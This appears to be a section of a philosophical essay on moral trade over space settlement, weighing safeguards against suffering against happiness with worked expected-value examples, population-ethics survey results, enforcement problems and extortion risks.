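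### The bargain in numbers

Both sides might gain from a deal in the earlier example, where expansion produces 1,000,000 units of happiness and 10,000 of suffering. Suppose that opponents have a 2 per cent chance of blocking expansion, and that blocking it leaves almost no happiness or suffering. Under the deal, they stop trying. In return, supporters adopt safeguards that are certain to reduce suffering by 30 per cent but also reduce happiness by 1 per cent.

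| | Expected happiness | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, with a 2 per cent chance of blocking | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Fight, with a 0.1 per cent chance of blocking | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Deal | 990,000 | 7,000 |

With a 2 per cent chance of success, fighting prevents 200 units of suffering on average, while the deal prevents 3,000. Supporters lose 20,000 units of happiness on average from a fight and 10,000 from the deal. Both sides are better off with the deal, even before counting what they would have spent on campaigning.

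If the chance of blocking is only 0.1 per cent, fighting prevents 10 units of suffering, so opponents need the deal even more. But supporters lose only 1,000 units of happiness from a fight, a tenth of what they would give up under the deal, so they no longer have a self-interested reason to accept it. Someone who counted only happiness would want the deal if the chance of blocking were above 1 per cent. A classical utilitarian, who also values the reduction in suffering, would want it above about 0.7 per cent.

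A smaller deal might still work. If safeguards reduced happiness at the same rate, supporters could give up 900 units of happiness to prevent 270 units of suffering, and both sides would do better than by fighting. However, this is less than a tenth of the original concession. Supporters would also be harder to persuade if safeguards meant giving up a lot of happiness. If safeguards reduced happiness by 15 per cent, the upper end of Gloor's rough estimate, someone who counted only happiness would accept them only to avoid a risk of more than 15 per cent.

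Supporters of expansion may have to give up fairly little to accept safeguards, because a society can be blissful without containing agony. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call an outcome that satisfies two moral views at once a "hybrid good". Their example is a society whose members are both very happy and very wise, which could please people who value only happiness and people who mainly value wisdom. They also think that a minority who cared about digital minds could bargain for much better treatment of them, if this required little sacrifice from the majority.

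Another of their examples suits suffering-focused people less well. People with common-sense values settle the Milky Way, total utilitarians take every other galaxy, and each group gets nearly everything it wants. Suffering-focused people could not be satisfied with a galaxy of their own, since agony in someone else's galaxy matters to them just as much. They want a rule that applies everywhere, and they might give up stars to get it. If they owned 2 per cent of the stars in the example and would otherwise leave them empty, supporters could gain about 20,000 units of happiness by taking them over. That would be twice what supporters would lose through the safeguards, so they would have a reason to agree even if nobody could block them.

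### What supporters might concede for nothing

Some supporters would want the safeguards even without pressure to accept them. The safeguards would reduce happiness by 10,000 units and suffering by 3,000, so anyone who weights suffering more than about 3.3 times as heavily as happiness should favor them. For instance, a person who sets k at 50 would support expansion without safeguards, which scores 500,000, but would much prefer expansion with them, which scores 640,000.

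Classical utilitarians who are unsure of their view might agree too. Suppose someone is 95 per cent confident that k is 1 but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is 100. The weighted average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, which is enough to justify the safeguards.

This calculation depends on assuming that a unit of happiness matters equally on both views. One could instead assume that a unit of suffering matters equally on both, and that happiness counts for a hundredth as much on the second view. Happiness then has an average weight of about 0.95 against 1 for suffering, and the same person should refuse. Ord mentions the general problem that there is no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. Moral uncertainty therefore gives supporters a reason to take suffering seriously, but doesn't settle how much they should concede to reduce it.

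If supporters would adopt safeguards anyway, suffering-focused people gain nothing by offering something in return for them. Ord calls this a problem of counterfactual trust. In his example, Paul gives up meat in exchange for Victoria donating more. Paul has to trust that Victoria would not have donated more anyway, and she has to trust that he was not already about to give up meat. People often can't be sure what they themselves would have done, and it gets harder to judge the longer an agreement lasts. A charter meant to last for millions of years would be an extreme case.

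### How people weigh happiness against suffering

Surveys give some idea of what people would concede without a bargain. The overview *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* distinguishes between two things such surveys could measure, namely how much good a person thinks is needed to make up for something bad and how much bad they expect relative to good. People who disagree about expansion only because they expect different futures might settle it with evidence, but people with different values would have to compromise.

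In *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), Caviola, Althaus and colleagues asked Americans recruited online to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. In the first study, 474 people compared happiness like falling in love with unhappiness like being tortured. Some were asked about happy and unhappy people, and others about happy and unhappy periods within each life, but the two groups gave almost the same answers.

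In the second study, with 356 participants, Caviola and colleagues used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable), where −1 and +1 meant very mild feelings. In the third, they told 278 participants that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people in the imagined world weighed them equally.

| What participants compared | Average share that had to be happy | Approximate ratio of happy to unhappy |
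|---|---|---|
| Falling in love and torture | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 to 1 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Mild feelings of equal intensity | 61% | 1.5 to 1 |

On average, people gave suffering somewhat more weight than happiness, but far less than the ratio of roughly 100 to 1 at which Gloor thinks negative-leaning views start to focus on preventing bad outcomes. In the equal-intensity study, the most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what a classical utilitarian would say.

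Reading these ratios as values of k would be a mistake, because participants seem to have wanted a comfortable majority of happy people in every case and adjusted it only modestly for intensity. If someone at −100 suffers a hundred times as much as someone at −1, a classical utilitarian would want more than 99 per cent of people to be mildly happy before accepting a world where the rest suffered extremely, but participants asked for only 82 per cent. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, a classical utilitarian would be satisfied if just over 1 per cent were happy, but participants asked for 62 per cent.

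Answers also depend on the question. When Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives, participants thought an extremely happy person would improve the world about as much as an extremely unhappy one would worsen it. This counts against the idea that most people accept the procreation asymmetry. But the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* describes a pilot study in which the same team asked 172 people when they would push a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. This result may be the most relevant to expansion, because creating a world is closer to what settlers would do, but it comes from one small pilot.

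The Center for Reducing Suffering puts more weight on how people's preferences change with population size. In another of the team's studies, participants preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but on average they preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their median ideal size for a happy civilisation was only 1.5 million. They always preferred the smaller of two unhappy civilisations, and this preference strengthened as the numbers grew. The Center infers that most people care more about preventing a vast miserable population than about creating a vast happy one. The researchers had told participants that overpopulation would not be a problem, though some may have worried about it anyway, and nobody has tested populations on the scale of a galaxy. The Center also cites a 2017 Future of Life Institute survey of 14,866 people, in which about a third chose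 minimising suffering as the most important aim for a future civilisation, more than chose any other.

People also want humanity to survive. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, who considered preventing extinction a priority that deserved far more resources. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5 per cent. In an earlier paper, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British and American public and from among British students. These participants also wanted to prevent extinction. They did not think it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover, but they did when extinction meant losing a utopian future.

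None of these studies included a question about a charter. Their combined results suggest that much of the public would like protection against both extinction and severe suffering, and would care less about how many galaxies humanity settles. The people with the power to settle space may differ from the public. Tomasik expects them to want expansion unusually strongly, because people who don't want it are less likely to develop the technology.

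### Promises after power shifts

Opponents of expansion would make their main concession as soon as they let the ships leave, but supporters would have to maintain the safeguards for as long as the settlements lasted. Once the settlers were out of reach, opponents would have no way to retaliate if the safeguards lapsed.

An irreversible launch could be the last round, which weakens the argument from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose that cheating gains one side 10 units today but loses it 4 in every later round, because the other side stops cooperating. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, the cheater can expect nine more and a total loss of 36, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If the chance is always 50 per cent, it can expect only one more round and a loss of 4, which is less than it gained by cheating.

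Ord suggests that the parties to a trade could put money aside and forfeit it if they broke the agreement. He also points out that trust is especially hard for consequentialists. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it would not damage anyone's reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to keep the deal when breaking it has better results. That could apply to a classical utilitarian who came to see the safeguards as a waste of happiness, or to a negative utilitarian who had promised not to obstruct a launch. People who think breaking promises is wrong in itself make better trading partners.

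Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that the result of bargaining depends on each side's power and on what would happen without an agreement, both of which can change. If Tomasik is right about who will hold power, suffering-focused people will have less to bargain with over time, so they should want a binding agreement early, but supporters who expect to grow stronger have a reason to wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligent AI could make contracts nobody can break, but supporters would still have to sign one while they still needed something from suffering-focused people.

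Opponents would keep some leverage if they could suspend further launches after a breach. Settlers who had obeyed a ban on suffering for generations might also keep obeying it out of habit once nobody could enforce it. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing what is just, even if they start for the wrong reasons.

### Threats to create suffering

A group can also bargain by threatening to do something terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved. Suffering-focused people would be obvious targets for such threats, because creating suffering might take very few resources and they would give up a lot to prevent it.

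A footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, shows how much damage threats could do if carried out. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources go to making the worst things possible, because someone refused to give in to a threat, and the other 99 per cent go to making the best. If good and bad count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 instead of 100. If bad counts 100 times as much, it is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who won't make threats could lose most of their resources to people who will.

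Supporters of expansion should therefore want a suffering ban for their own protection. By the footnote's figures, threats reduce the future's value by 2 per cent for a classical utilitarian. If a ban reliably prevented those threats and reduced that value by only 1 per cent, it would be worth having even for someone who gave suffering no extra weight.

A rule against threats is difficult to write. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it is legal for Bob to ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be distressingly sad. They doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented the most harmful threats, or that such a system would last. The line between bargaining and extortion is also unclear in negotiations over space settlement. Offering to add safeguards is a trade if supporters would otherwise have expanded without them because they are expensive, but it is extortion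 if supporters designed a cruel settlement only so that someone would pay them to change it. Opponents could also commit extortion by threatening to block a settlement they did not really mind.

Any payment for reducing suffering could encourage people to threaten more of it. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He thinks this could reduce the benefits of moral trade but not make it harmful overall, since people would stop making offers that they believed did more harm than good. But stopping may be harder for someone facing a threat to torture a million digital minds.

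### Could the ban become a veto?

Supporters might accept modest safeguards and still fear how later officials would use them. Since no settlement can prove that it will never cause severe suffering, an inspector with a lexical view could always find a reason to refuse permission, and an agreement that was supposed to reduce the happiness by 1 per cent might end up eliminating it.

Even a small chance that the ban turns into a complete veto would make signing worse for supporters than fighting. If opponents have a 2 per cent chance of blocking expansion, supporters who fight lose 20,000 units of happiness on average. Supporters who sign lose 10,000 for certain, plus the remaining 990,000 if the ban becomes a veto. A 1 per cent chance of a veto would raise their average loss to 19,900, and at any chance much higher than that they would do better to fight.

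Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the related worry that a majority could ban things that it doesn't particularly value but a minority values highly. Their example is the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, adds that a hedonist might regard this as a ban on the best goods money can buy. A cautious authority might similarly forbid new kinds of intense experience because it could not rule out that some were painful.

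The drafters could reduce this risk by naming the forbidden acts, agreeing in advance what evidence a settlement must provide, and letting an independent court overrule an inspector who refused permission without identifying a specific danger. These limits would weaken the ban, because if nobody could tell whether a new kind of mind was suffering, the inspector would have no specific danger to identify and the court would have to let the project go ahead. Suffering-focused people would probably want to forbid projects involving unfamiliar minds, and supporters might accept that if it applied only until researchers understood those minds.

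### Should anyone bargain over torture?

Some people will object to the whole approach because nobody should have to offer others something in return for refraining from torture. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, Parliament granted slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. Many people find that shameful, even if it helped to end slavery sooner.

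Ord thinks that people who believe in absolute moral limits can still trade if they do not break those limits themselves. He adds that governments already give people selfish reasons to behave well, such as by threatening murderers with prison. A suffering-focused person who signed the deal would not be torturing anyone. But the deal leaves 7,000 units of suffering, and someone who believes in a duty to rescue victims could not promise to leave those responsible alone. The charter could ask signatories only to stop blocking launches, leaving them free to help victims and campaign for stricter rules.

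The victims would have no say. Ord accepts that moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people who take no part in it, though he thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. Animals and digital minds that do not yet exist cannot trade, so suffering-focused people would be giving up some of their protection without their permission, because they expected to save more of them that way.

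Keeping deliberate cruelty out of the bargain could limit this objection. The charter could ban torture without compensating anyone, as the law already does, and leave the parties to negotiate over burdensome precautions against accidental suffering, such as slower settlement or extra research on digital minds. Most supporters of expansion would lose nothing they wanted under such a ban, and people who threatened to torture others would know they would get nothing for stopping.
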